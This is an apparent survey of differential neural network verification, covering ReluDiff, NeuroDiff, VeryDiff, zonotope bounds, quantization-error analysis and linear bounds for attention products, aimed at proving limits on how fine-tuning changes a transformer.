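# Scaling differential neural network verification from small ReLU networks to fine-tuned transformers

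## Comparing two versions of a network by proof

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves. A network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list, such as one score for each possible label. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about the network's outputs for every input in a given set. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the general form of the task. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a set S of unsafe outputs, the verifier has to show that f(x) lies outside S for every x in X. The set X is called the *input region*. It is usually a box or a ball around one known input, such as all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel.

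Such a region holds infinitely many inputs, and a test set can cover only finitely many of them. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), who introduced the differential method in *ReluDiff*, point out that tests can find adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) but can never show that none exist. A single failing input is enough to show that the statement is false, so practical verifiers combine testing with proof. A run ends when the program proves the statement, finds a real counterexample, or runs out of time or memory without an answer.

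### How a verifier reaches its answer

A simple network alternates two operations. The affine step multiplies the current vector by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry. In most verification research this function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A verifier can apply the affine step to a whole box of inputs exactly. The ReLU is hard to handle exactly only where its input may be either positive or negative, because its graph bends at zero.

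At such a point the verifier uses a *relaxation*, which replaces the function with simpler upper and lower bounds, usually straight lines. For example, if the input x lies between -1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between the lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. At x = 0 the true value is 0, but the lines allow anything from 0 to 1/2. This slack carries into every later layer and may grow there.

Because the bounds always enclose the true values, anything proved about the enclosure also holds for the network. A verifier with this property is *sound*, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true. It may still fail to prove a true statement when slack in the bounds makes the set of possible outputs look larger than it is. Soundness usually applies to the network as computed with exact real numbers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP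 2026)*, warn that a running network uses finite-precision arithmetic, so its outputs may differ from the exact ones, and near the boundary of a property the difference can change the verdict.

When the bounds are too loose, verifiers usually use *branch and bound*, which splits a problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard loop. The verifier tries the whole problem first. If it gets a false alarm, meaning an apparent violation that does not occur in the real network, it picks one ReLU and handles negative and positive inputs to it as separate cases. Within each case the ReLU is a straight line, so its slack disappears. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample. Splitting every ReLU would make the analysis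 exact, but *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) notes that a network with n of them could then require 2ⁿ separate calculations. The running time therefore depends largely on which neuron the verifier chooses to split next.

### Two meanings of "the same"

A verifier can also take two networks. Write f1 for the *reference model*, the network before a change, and f2 for the *updated model*, the network after it. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, work with two definitions of sameness that recur throughout this literature. The models are *epsilon-equivalent* on an input region X if

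‖f1(x) − f2(x)‖ < ε for every x in X.

The double bars stand for a measure of the size of a vector. If that measure is the largest entry, the formula means that no single output moves by ε or more. The models are *Top-1 equivalent* on X if

argmaxᵢ f1,ᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ f2,ᵢ(x) for every x in X,

where f1,ᵢ(x) is the i-th output of the reference model and argmax picks the position of the largest one. Both models then rank the same output first everywhere in the region.

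Neither property implies the other. Outputs of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by only 0.02 in each entry but have different top choices. Multiplying every positive output by ten keeps the same top choice but changes the values greatly. However, if the reference model's top output exceeds every other output by at least 2ε at some input, and the update changes each output by less than ε, the top choice stays the same. A variant of Top-1 equivalence builds on this by requiring agreement only where a model is confident.

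*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proved that deciding epsilon-equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same of Top-1 equivalence. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the instance's size. This worst-case difficulty also applies to verifying a single network, yet existing tools can do so in many useful cases.

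### Why prove only the change

The first reason is that a good specification is hard to write. As Bollig (2026) observes in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog. Comparing two networks avoids this problem because the reference network serves as the specification. The proof then only needs a limit on how far apart the two networks' answers may be, not a definition of a correct answer.

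The other reason is that developers change a network after they check it. They prune it (set some weights to zero), round its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. A conventional verifier has to start from scratch after each change, which Ugare and colleagues give as a reason why developers rely on test accuracy instead. In language models, fine-tuning can also weaken the original model's safety features even when the new training data contain nothing harmful, according to the research summarized in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026). A *change bound*, a proved limit on how far some quantity in the updated model can lie from the same quantity in the reference model, would give a maximum size for such side effects.

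A proof of equivalence shows only that the updated model matches the reference model, so if the reference model gives a dangerous answer, the updated model gives it too. Fine-tuning is meant to change some answers, so equivalence is not desirable on every input. These proofs are best suited to inputs where behaviour should stay the same, for example requests that the reference model refuses and the updated model should still refuse.

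*Differential verification* compares two networks by tracking the difference between them layer by layer. A simpler method, *independent bounding*, bounds each network's outputs separately and then subtracts, without using the fact that both networks receive the same input. Paulsen and colleagues show how loose the resulting bounds can be with the functions 2.1x and 2x, for x between -1 and 1. Their separate ranges are [-2.1, 2.1] and [-2, 2], and subtracting these intervals gives a difference of up to 4.1 in either direction. The true difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in either direction. Differential verification needs a *bounding rule* for each kind of layer, which turns bounds on the layer's inputs into bounds on its outputs. It works best when the two networks have matching layers, so that each neuron has a counterpart. Pruned, rounded and fine-tuned networks normally match their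 originals in this way.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related problem. It compares one network on two slightly different inputs, whereas equivalence verification compares two networks on one input. The two problems share techniques, but verifying a single network doesn't involve accounting for a difference in weights.

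### One block of a transformer

Published differential verifiers mostly handle the simple ReLU networks described above. Language models use a different architecture, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks that have the same layout but different weights. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that is tiny by today's standards, has 12 blocks, 124 million parameters and a vector of 768 numbers for each token.

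In GPT-2, a block begins with *layer normalization*. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales and shifts each entry by amounts learned in training. The formula in *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) includes a small constant under the square root to keep the divisor above zero. Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use a simpler variant called RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries and neither subtracts the mean nor adds a shift. Bollig presents the original transformer design, which normalizes after each of the additions described below.

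Next comes *attention*, the step in which tokens exchange information. Three weight matrices turn each normalized vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by the square root of the length of these vectors, is the *attention score*, and it determines how strongly the first token draws on the second. In a model that writes text from left to right, a token may draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The *softmax* function turns the scores of each token into positive weights that sum to one: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Finally the block adds up the value vectors in these proportions. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, and d as the length of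 a query, the whole computation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where softmax acts on each row separately and, in a left-to-right model, ignores later tokens. A block runs several such computations, or heads, side by side, and one more weight matrix merges their results.

The block then adds the merged result to the vectors that came in, so attention adjusts each token's vector rather than replacing it. This step is called *residual addition*. The block normalizes the vectors again and passes them to the *feed-forward part*, a small network that processes each token separately. In GPT-2, this network expands each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth variant of the ReLU, and shrinks the result back to 768. A second residual addition completes the block. After the last block, a final matrix produces one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns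 these scores into probabilities for the next token. For a language model, Top-1 equivalence on a single prediction means that both versions assign the highest probability to the same next token.

### What LoRA and RLHF change

Fine-tuning leaves this layout alone and changes numbers inside the matrices. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way of doing so. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the updated model uses

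W + BA

in place of W. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. With B of size 768 by 8 and A of size 8 by 768, the *LoRA update* BA has only 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2 per cent as many. Its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can push a vector, is at most 8. Low rank does not mean small: an update along a single direction can still be large. It also does not mean that few weights change, since the product BA can alter every entry of W. Developers choose which matrices receive an update, often those that produce queries and values, sometimes all the large matrices in the block.

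*RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, refers to the training signal, not the form of the weight change. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The resulting *RLHF update* may change every weight in the model, or the developer may confine it to LoRA matrices, which makes it a LoRA update as well. Training commonly includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model's output probabilities. Because that penalty is an average over sampled texts, it limits drift in typical cases but does not bound it for the worst input in a region.

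Either kind of update changes the weights, but its effects then pass through steps that contain no weights, such as the query-key product and the softmax. These steps are hard to verify even for a single model. Verifiers for feed-forward networks have become practical tools, but those for transformers lag behind, which *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) attributes to softmax attention. Ladner and Althoff, who bound individual parts of language models, report that such verifiers do not yet scale to a full model. Comparing two models requires propagating a bound on their difference through every operation, from the first normalization to the last residual addition, across dozens of blocks. Which of these steps still lack a usable rule for bounding the difference, and which have a rule that gives bounds that are too loose, or requires too much computation, in a model with billions of parameters?

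## How differential verifiers bound the change in ReLU networks

At each layer, a differential verifier bounds the values in the reference model, the values in the updated model, and the difference between the two. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. The verifier then propagates the bounds on this difference through to the output, using one rule for linear layers and another for ReLUs.

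### Linear layers

Let x be the vector that reaches a given layer in f1, and y the vector that reaches the matching layer in f2. The two layers multiply these vectors by weight matrices W1 and W2. Adding and subtracting W1y gives

W1x − W2y = W1(x − y) + (W1 − W2)y.

The term W1(x − y) is the change from earlier layers, multiplied by the reference weights. The term (W1 − W2)y is the change caused by the difference in this layer's weights. If the layers also add constant vectors b1 and b2, the total change includes their difference, b1 − b2. The equation is exact, so the rule itself introduces no slack. Teuber and colleagues use this form in their tool, VeryDiff. The earlier tool ReluDiff, by Paulsen and colleagues, uses the equivalent form W2(x − y) + (W1 − W2)x.

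The running example in *ReluDiff* shows how much the linear rule tightens the bounds. A neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂, and rounding the weights to whole numbers turns this into 2x₁ − 2x₂. The input x₁ lies between 4 and 6, and x₂ between 1 and 5. Bounding the two versions independently puts their difference between −12.9 and 11.3. The linear rule uses the weight differences to get −0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies between −1.1 and −0.5.

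The verifier must also bound the updated model's values, because they appear in the term (W1 − W2)y. Large values amplify the effect of small weight differences, and loose bounds on these values loosen the bound on the change. In each product, only the vector depends on the input, since the weights are fixed and known exactly.

### The nine ReLU cases

Here, a is the input to a ReLU in f1, b is the input to its counterpart in f2, and d = a − b is the change so far. The verifier uses the bounds on a and b to classify each neuron as *active* (its input is never negative in the region), *inactive* (never positive) or *unstable* (possibly either). Each pair of neurons therefore has nine possible combinations of states, which VeryDiff treats as follows.

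| Neuron in f1 | Neuron in f2 | Change after the ReLU | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | exact |
| active | active | d | exact |
| active | inactive | a | exact |
| inactive | active | −b | exact |
| unstable | inactive | ReLU(a) | reuses the relaxation from f1 |
| inactive | unstable | −ReLU(b) | reuses the relaxation from f2 |
| unstable | active | ReLU(a) − b | new relaxation |
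| active | unstable | a − ReLU(b) | new relaxation |
| unstable | unstable | ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) | new relaxation |

When one neuron is unstable and the other is inactive, the change equals the unstable neuron's output, up to sign. The verifier has already relaxed that neuron to bound the network it belongs to, so bounding the change adds no further slack.

If the neuron in f1 is unstable and its counterpart is active, the change after the ReLU is d + ReLU(−a). The second term corrects the change before the ReLU, d, and is nonzero only where a is negative. A linear relaxation of this correction has less slack than the distance by which the range of a extends below zero. In two similar networks this distance is usually short, because a stays close to b and b is never negative. If the neuron in f1 is active and its counterpart is unstable, the same reasoning applies with the signs reversed.

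When both neurons are unstable, the verifier uses the fact that a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart. The change after the ReLU therefore lies between 0 and d, the change before it. This keeps the slack in proportion to the change between the networks, however large their internal values are.

Let f1 = ReLU(x) and f2 = ReLU(1.01x), with x between -1 and 1. Bounding the outputs independently gives [0, 1] and [0, 1.01], and subtracting these intervals bounds the difference by [-1.01, 1]. A differential verifier first computes the change before the ReLU, x − 1.01x = −0.01x, which lies in [-0.01, 0.01]. Both neurons are unstable, so the change after the ReLU lies between 0 and this value, and therefore also in [-0.01, 0.01]. This interval is about a hundred times narrower, but still wider than the true range of [-0.01, 0], since both networks output zero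 for negative x and the difference is −0.01x for positive x.

In the extreme case where a network is compared with an exact copy of itself, W1 − W2 is zero at every layer, the change starts at zero, and both rules keep it there. Paulsen and colleagues used this case to test existing single-network verifiers. They joined the two copies into one larger network whose output is the difference, then tried to prove with each tool that this output stays near zero. ReluVal ran for several hours without finishing, and DeepPoly cannot prove the statement however long it runs. ReluDiff needed less than a second, for any tolerance. The older tools fail because they relax the two copies of each unstable neuron separately, as if one copy could output a high value while the other outputs a low one.

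### Splitting the input region

If the bound on the outputs is still too wide, ReluDiff runs both networks on a few sample inputs to look for a real violation. If it finds none, it cuts the range of one input variable in half and analyses each half. In the example above, a cut at x = 0 makes the bound exact, because both neurons are inactive on [-1, 0], where the change is 0, and active on [0, 1], where the change is −0.01x.

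With many inputs, it matters which one the verifier cuts. A single-network verifier such as ReluVal picks the input with the most influence on the output, while ReluDiff picks the one with the most influence on the difference between the two networks' outputs. ReluDiff estimates this influence by subtracting the networks' gradients (the rates at which their outputs respond to each input) and multiplying by the width of the input's range. In one small example, ReluVal's measure is 1.65 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so it would cut x₁. But the two networks respond almost identically to x₁, and most of their disagreement comes from x₂, so ReluDiff cuts x₂. VeryDiff also estimates how much each cut would reduce the number of unstable neurons in later layers.

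With tighter bounds, a verifier can split the input region into fewer pieces. On one property of a set of aircraft-control networks, ReluVal had to examine more than 66 million pieces and ReluDiff about 66,000. But these networks have only five inputs. Paulsen and colleagues designed ReluDiff for control applications with few input signals, and they leave open whether halving one input at a time works well elsewhere. Language models have far more inputs. If all 768 entries of a single GPT-2 token embedding may vary, halving each entry once produces 2⁷⁶⁸ pieces.

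### From constant bounds to tilted planes

ReluDiff keeps its bounds as formulas in the network's inputs for as long as it can. At an unstable neuron, it usually replaces the formula with two numbers, a minimum and a maximum. The bounds for later layers then can't account for two changes that come from the same input and partly cancel. For two unstable neurons, the algorithm as printed also has a looser limit on one side than the one given in a footnote. In the example with 1.01x, the printed algorithm would give [-1.01, 0.01], while the footnote's limit gives [-0.01, 0.01].

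Later in 2020, *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) replaced these constants with tilted planes. Suppose that d lies between −r and r when it reaches a pair of unstable neurons. ReluDiff allows the change after the neurons to be anything from −r to r, whatever the value of d. NeuroDiff bounds it between (d − r)/2 and (d + r)/2. The extreme values are the same, but for any given d the range is half as wide, and the bounds still depend on d and therefore on the inputs that determine it.

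After relaxing a pair of unstable neurons, NeuroDiff can also represent their difference as a new variable, such as x₃, in the following layers. If one path through the network adds x₃ and another subtracts it, the two terms cancel, along with any slack in x₃. In the paper's running example, independent bounding gives a difference interval about 43 wide. ReluDiff reduces this to 5.7, the tilted planes to 3.4, and the planes and a hidden variable together to 2.8.

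On a larger network, the two ideas tightened the bound more together than either did alone. Paulsen and Wang tested an image classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, letting every pixel vary by 8 of its 255 grey levels, and measured the average bound after a single pass without splitting. An improved version of ReluDiff gave 3.80. Adding only the hidden variables gave 3.77, adding only the planes gave 2.39, and adding both gave 1.30. A hidden variable helps little if the slack behind it is already large, and the tilted planes keep that slack small.

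Each extra variable slows NeuroDiff down, because the tool spends most of its time multiplying weight matrices by the coefficients of its formulas, and each variable adds another column of coefficients. NeuroDiff therefore limits the number of variables and gives priority to unstable neurons in the earliest layers, where slack can grow through the most subsequent layers. It also doesn't allow one hidden variable to refer to another, so creating one in a later layer erases the references to earlier ones.

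### Zonotopes and shared generators

VeryDiff gets this kind of cancellation throughout the network by using zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set of vectors as

c + Gε, with every entry of ε between -1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre. Each column of the matrix G is a *generator*, which gives how far one variable in ε can move each entry from the centre. A linear layer with weights W and constant b maps the centre to Wc + b and the generators to WG exactly. The range of an entry is its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients in G. For an unstable ReLU, the verifier replaces the function with a sloped line and adds one new variable to cover the gap between the two.

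The earlier example shows why it matters which variables two zonotopes have in common. Let ε₁ = x be the input. The output of f1 = ReLU(x) becomes

0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂,

where ε₂ covers the slack of the relaxation. The output of f2 = ReLU(1.01x) becomes

0.2525 + 0.505ε₁ + 0.2525ε₃.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves −0.0025 − 0.005ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ − 0.2525ε₃, whose range is [−0.51, 0.505]. The input terms almost cancel because both networks use the same ε₁. The ε₂ and ε₃ terms don't cancel because they describe the slack of two separate relaxations, so one variable can be 1 while the other is −1. These two terms account for nearly all of the range's width.

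VeryDiff avoids this by tracking a third zonotope for the difference, the *differential zonotope*. Before the ReLU, it is −0.01ε₁. The rule for two unstable neurons turns it into −0.005ε₁ + 0.005ε₄, with a range of [-0.01, 0.01]. The coefficient of the new variable ε₄ is only 0.005 because ε₄ comes from relaxing a small difference, whereas ε₂ and ε₃ come from relaxing two large values.

All three zonotopes must share one list of variables. At the next linear layer, the verifier multiplies the differential zonotope by W1 and adds (W1 − W2) times the zonotope of f2. If ε₁ means the same input in both, its coefficients add with their signs and may cancel. If each zonotope had its own copy of ε₁, the verifier would have to assume the worst combination, as in independent bounding. VeryDiff therefore keeps the variables in four groups: the inputs, the relaxations in f1, the relaxations in f2, and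 the relaxations of the difference. A zonotope has a column of zeros for each variable it does not depend on. Athavale and colleagues, who built on VeryDiff in 2026, note that without this alignment the differential zonotope would be no tighter than plain subtraction. In their example, which compares two copies of a network with two hidden neurons, subtraction allows a difference of up to 1 in either direction, while the differential zonotope gives exactly 0.

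A pair of unstable neurons can add three variables, one for each network and one for the difference. The lists of variables grow with every layer that contains unstable neurons, but this takes little computation in a network with a few hundred neurons.

### The networks in the tests

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff ran on the same 49 networks. Forty-five belong to ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five output scores. Three more classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Paulsen and colleagues describe the first of these as having three layers of 100 neurons, the second two layers of 512, and the third four layers of 1,024. The last network recognizes human activities, such as walking or sitting, from 561 statistics of a phone's motion sensors, and has a single layer of 500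 neurons. The updated model in each pair was the original with its weights reduced from 32 to 16 bits, a very small change.

On these pairs, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties within 30 minutes each, while neither of the two single-network verifiers in the comparison proved more than 413. On the largest digit classifier, ReluDiff proved all 100 cases when three pixels could take any value, but only 22 when every pixel could vary by 3 grey levels. When 24 pixels could take any value on that same network, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 cases and the improved ReluDiff proved 1.

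VeryDiff ran on pruned ACAS Xu and MNIST networks and on several much smaller classifiers. The largest MNIST networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Every network in the three evaluations was fully connected, meaning each neuron received input from the whole previous layer. None was convolutional, the standard design for image recognition, which applies the same small set of weights across the whole image. Paulsen and colleagues saw no serious technical obstacle to convolutional layers but did not evaluate them, and Paulsen and Wang left them to future work. A convolution is a linear operation, so the linear rule applies to it unchanged, but how tight the bounds remain has not been measured.

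The classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons has about 4 million weights. The smallest GPT-2 has about 30 times as many parameters and contains operations these tools have no rules for.

### What VeryDiff proved

For epsilon-equivalence, Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, which they ran on the two networks joined into one. They also ran VeryDiff with the differential zonotope switched off, so that it subtracted the two networks' separate zonotopes instead. The table shows how many properties each setup proved with a limit of two minutes per property.

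| Networks | Properties | VeryDiff | VeryDiff without differential zonotopes | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned | 306 | 150 | 149 | 121 |
| MNIST, pruned | 701 | 352 | 23 | 175 |
| MNIST, pruned and retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 106 | not compared |

On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff beat α,β-CROWN. It found counterexamples for 153 of the 306 properties and left only three open. Differential tracking hardly contributed, since the version without it proved only one property fewer. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so both versions can split the input space very finely in two minutes, and even crude bounds suffice on small enough pieces. Differential tracking helped far more on MNIST, where 784 inputs make splitting much less effective. There the differential zonotope raised the number of properties proved from 23 to 352, while α,β-CROWN proved 175.

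The MNIST comparison with α,β-CROWN uses a single network with two layers of 100 neurons, from which the developers had removed 5 per cent of the neurons. Teuber and colleagues also adapted α,β-CROWN to run on one processor thread, so the figures do not show what it could do on stronger hardware. α,β-CROWN was still better at finding violations, with 110 on MNIST against 62 for VeryDiff. Teuber and colleagues suspect its built-in search for adversarial examples explains this.

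The retrained networks come closest to fine-tuning. Teuber and colleagues set 21 or 51 per cent of the weights to zero, then trained the networks further to restore their accuracy, which let gradient descent change the remaining weights. Differential tracking still raised the number of proofs more than fourfold, but only to 484 of 3,200 properties (15 per cent). Another 310 properties turned out to be false, and roughly three quarters stayed undecided.

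NeuroDiff needed a separate comparison because its code checks only one output score instead of all of them. On that narrower property, VeryDiff proved 457 MNIST cases to NeuroDiff's 410, and 169 ACAS Xu cases to 121. Replacing tilted planes with zonotopes was thus a solid improvement, but a much smaller one than replacing separate bounds with differential ones. The advantage also depends on the property, since differential zonotopes slightly reduced the number of proofs for Top-1 equivalence.

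### Where the gain shrinks

Teuber and colleagues report two conditions under which differential tracking helps less. One is a larger difference between the weights, which they tested on small networks that classify rice grains, using the confidence-based variant of Top-1 equivalence. When the absolute weight differences summed to less than 20, the median speed-up from differential zonotopes exceeded a factor of 100. The method worked best when the sum was below 100 and lost much of its advantage beyond that. The linear rule explains why, since every layer adds (W1 − W2)y to the change. As that term grows, the difference between the networks approaches the size of the values themselves, and there is less to gain from tracking it separately. The thresholds of 20 and 100 come from networks with at most 80 neurons per layer. Because a sum over all weights grows with the size of the network,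 these thresholds are a poor guide to large models.

The gains also depended on depth, and were smaller in networks with four hidden layers than in those with two. This is partly because the deeper networks had larger total weight differences. Teuber and colleagues conjecture that the rest of the drop comes from accumulated slack. Each relaxation encloses the output of the previous one, so the enclosure grows from layer to layer even where the true change does not. They advise making networks wider instead of deeper when equivalence proofs are planned. A transformer with dozens of blocks goes against that advice, although depth is also a difficulty for single-network verifiers.

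### The method in 2026

Athavale and colleagues applied differential zonotopes to one network with two slightly different inputs, in a tool called TwoSafe. The roles of the two terms in the linear rule change. The weights are identical, so (W1 − W2)y disappears, but the difference no longer starts at zero. If an input may lie anywhere in [0, 1] and the two versions of it may differ by at most 0.1, TwoSafe writes them as

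0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ and 0.5 + 0.45ε₁ + 0.05ε₃.

The shared variable ε₁ moves both inputs together through the region, and the private variables ε₂ and ε₃ let them differ by up to 0.1. Simpler encodings either miss some pairs of inputs or include impossible ones. Athavale and colleagues checked that this encoding is correct in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

TwoSafe tries to prove, across a large region of inputs and not only around one example, that whenever the network assigns its top label a probability above some threshold, no nearby input receives a different label. The previous tool for this task had handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe succeeded on an activity-recognition network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs, and on an ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 ReLUs. With a threshold of 0.7 and inputs that differed by at most 0.001, the activity-recognition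 network took 1.4 seconds and the deeper ACAS Xu network almost two hours. That fits the warning about depth, but the activity-recognition network had also been trained in a way that makes verification easier. When its inputs could differ by up to 0.01, TwoSafe ran out of memory or time at every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 and succeeded only at 0.99.

The ReluDiff tests reduced the precision of the weights only, but many quantized networks also round the values that pass between layers. The original and quantized networks then apply different nonlinear functions, and the argument for two unstable neurons no longer holds, because rounding can push two almost equal numbers a full step apart. QEBVerif, a 2023 verifier built for such networks, has its own rules for bounding the difference. It first computes fast interval bounds and, if they are too loose, uses an exact but slow optimization method.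 It also has a symbolic mode that tracks linear relations between values.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) compared this symbolic mode with zonotopes on ten ACAS Xu networks, using 6, 8 or 10 bits. Its method sends a separate zonotope through each network and subtracts at the end, so it is a form of independent bounding and does not use differential zonotopes. It compensates with better relaxations. One rule handles rounding and clamping (cutting values off at a minimum and maximum) in a single step, and a more precise variant adds linear constraints that exclude impossible outputs, such as a negative output from a ReLU.

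Constrained zonotopes gave tighter bounds than QEBVerif on small input regions and looser bounds on large ones. When each input could vary by 3/256, the error interval was 1.4 wide on average with constrained zonotopes and 8.5 with QEBVerif. At 6/256, the averages were 4.7 and 14.9. QEBVerif was tighter from 13/256 on, and at 26/256 it averaged 435, against 706 for constrained zonotopes. In a small region most neurons are stable, so there is little slack for tracking the difference to cancel, and the quality of each individual relaxation matters more. As the region grows, more neurons become unstable and tracking the difference helps more.

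The weakness of separate bounds is especially clear when the quantized network gets more bits. Extra bits make it more faithful to the original, so a good bound on the error should shrink. At 19/256 QEBVerif's bound did shrink, while both kinds of zonotope bound, which were almost entirely slack, changed by less than 0.3 per cent between 6 and 10 bits. Giving the two networks a common set of input variables did not help. The average width for plain zonotopes was 361.2 with shared inputs and 361.1 without. Sharing the input removed about half the width in the small example with 1.01x, but it made no practical difference after six layers of separate relaxations.

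None of these bounds would be much use as a guarantee. Paulsen and colleagues give the range of ACAS Xu scores as -0.5 to 0.5, so even an error interval of 1.4 is wider than the full range. However, the bounds come from a single pass without input splitting or QEBVerif's exact second stage, either of which would tighten them but take more time.

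## Attention scores: products in which both factors change

In a ReLU network, each multiplication combines a fixed weight with a value that depends on the input. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, which both depend on the input. Suppose a model represents two tokens by the numbers s and t, and computes the query 2s and the key 3t. The score is then 6st. Doubling both s and t quadruples the score, so it is not a linear function of the input, even though the model has no activation function. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* and named this problem *cross-nonlinearity*.

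A verifier can't remove the slack by treating a few cases separately. A single split makes a ReLU exact, but the surface xy is curved everywhere. Cutting the range of x or y into smaller pieces reduces the slack but leaves some in every piece.

### A plane above and a plane below

An attention score is a sum of products, one for each coordinate of the query and the key, so Shi and colleagues bound one product xy at a time. By this stage the verifier has already proved that x lies between xₘᵢₙ and xₘₐₓ, and y between yₘᵢₙ and yₘₐₓ. Within that rectangle,

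yₘᵢₙ·x + xₘᵢₙ·y − xₘᵢₙ·yₘᵢₙ ≤ xy ≤ yₘₐₓ·x + xₘᵢₙ·y − xₘᵢₙ·yₘₐₓ.

The outer expressions are planes. The slack of the lower plane, meaning xy minus the plane, is (x − xₘᵢₙ)(y − yₘᵢₙ). It is zero where x or y is at its minimum and greatest where both are at their maximum, where it equals the product of the two ranges. The slack of the upper plane, (x − xₘᵢₙ)(yₘₐₓ − y), has the same maximum, at another corner. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the lower plane is −x − y − 1. At x = y = 1, the product is 1 and the plane is −3, so the slack is 4.

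Shi and colleagues proved that no other plane has a smaller average slack over the rectangle. In the example, the average is 1. They also proved that a plane touching the surface along the two opposite edges has the same average slack. They chose one of the two planes and used it for every product.

To bound a whole score, the verifier starts from linear formulas in the input that bound each query and key entry. It substitutes these formulas into the planes, choosing the upper or lower formula for each entry according to the sign of that entry's coefficient, and sums the results over the coordinates. The sum is also linear in the input, so contributions from different coordinates can cancel, which is lost with interval bounds.

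Shi and colleagues trained small transformers to tell positive from negative reviews and measured the *certified radius*, the largest distance that one word's embedding can move in any direction while the verifier still proves that the label stays the same. On Yelp reviews, a one-layer model had an average radius of 0.483 with planes and 0.0003 with intervals. With three layers, the figures were 0.072 and less than a billionth. In both models, the nearest real word that changed the label when substituted was about 1.0 away, so the certified radius with planes fell from 48 per cent of that distance with one layer to 7 per cent with three. Softmax and other operations also loosened the bounds, and the models used a simplified normalization. Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because they considered them too hard to verify tightly.

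Attention also increases the computation needed to carry the formulas through the network. The tightest method works backward from each layer to the input, but it needs separate coefficients for each pair of positions because every token can depend on every other. Shi and colleagues work forward through attention and backward through everything else. On a reduced Yelp model, this took 26 seconds and gave an average radius of 0.946, compared with 140 seconds and 0.947 for the fully backward method. Working forward throughout took 12 seconds but gave only 0.599.

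### Choosing a better plane

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two tied planes in a tool called BuFFeT. Let U₁ be the upper plane of Shi and colleagues and U₂ the opposite one. Both lie above xy, so at every point the lower of the two is the better bound:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

This bound has a crease, so it is no longer a plane, and tracking every combination of planes through the later layers would take exponentially more time. But the crease is a ReLU, which verifiers already know how to relax. For any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. Using αz in place of the ReLU gives the plane

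(1 − α)U₁ + αU₂.

Setting α to 0 gives the plane of Shi and colleagues, setting it to 1 gives the opposite plane, and values in between blend the two. The same construction works for lower planes. In the example with x and y between -1 and 1, the halfway blend of the two lower planes is the constant −1. Its average slack is still 1, but its maximum slack is 2 instead of 4.

BuFFeT comes in two versions. The rule-based version sets α to 0 or 1 for each product, whichever leaves the smaller area between the ReLU and its relaxation. This choice requires some information about how x and y vary together. If the verifier has only their separate ranges, U₁ − U₂ can be anything from −R to R, where R is the product of the ranges, so the two areas are equal. The optimized version starts from random values of α and adjusts them all by gradient descent to raise the proved margin between the correct label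 and the others.

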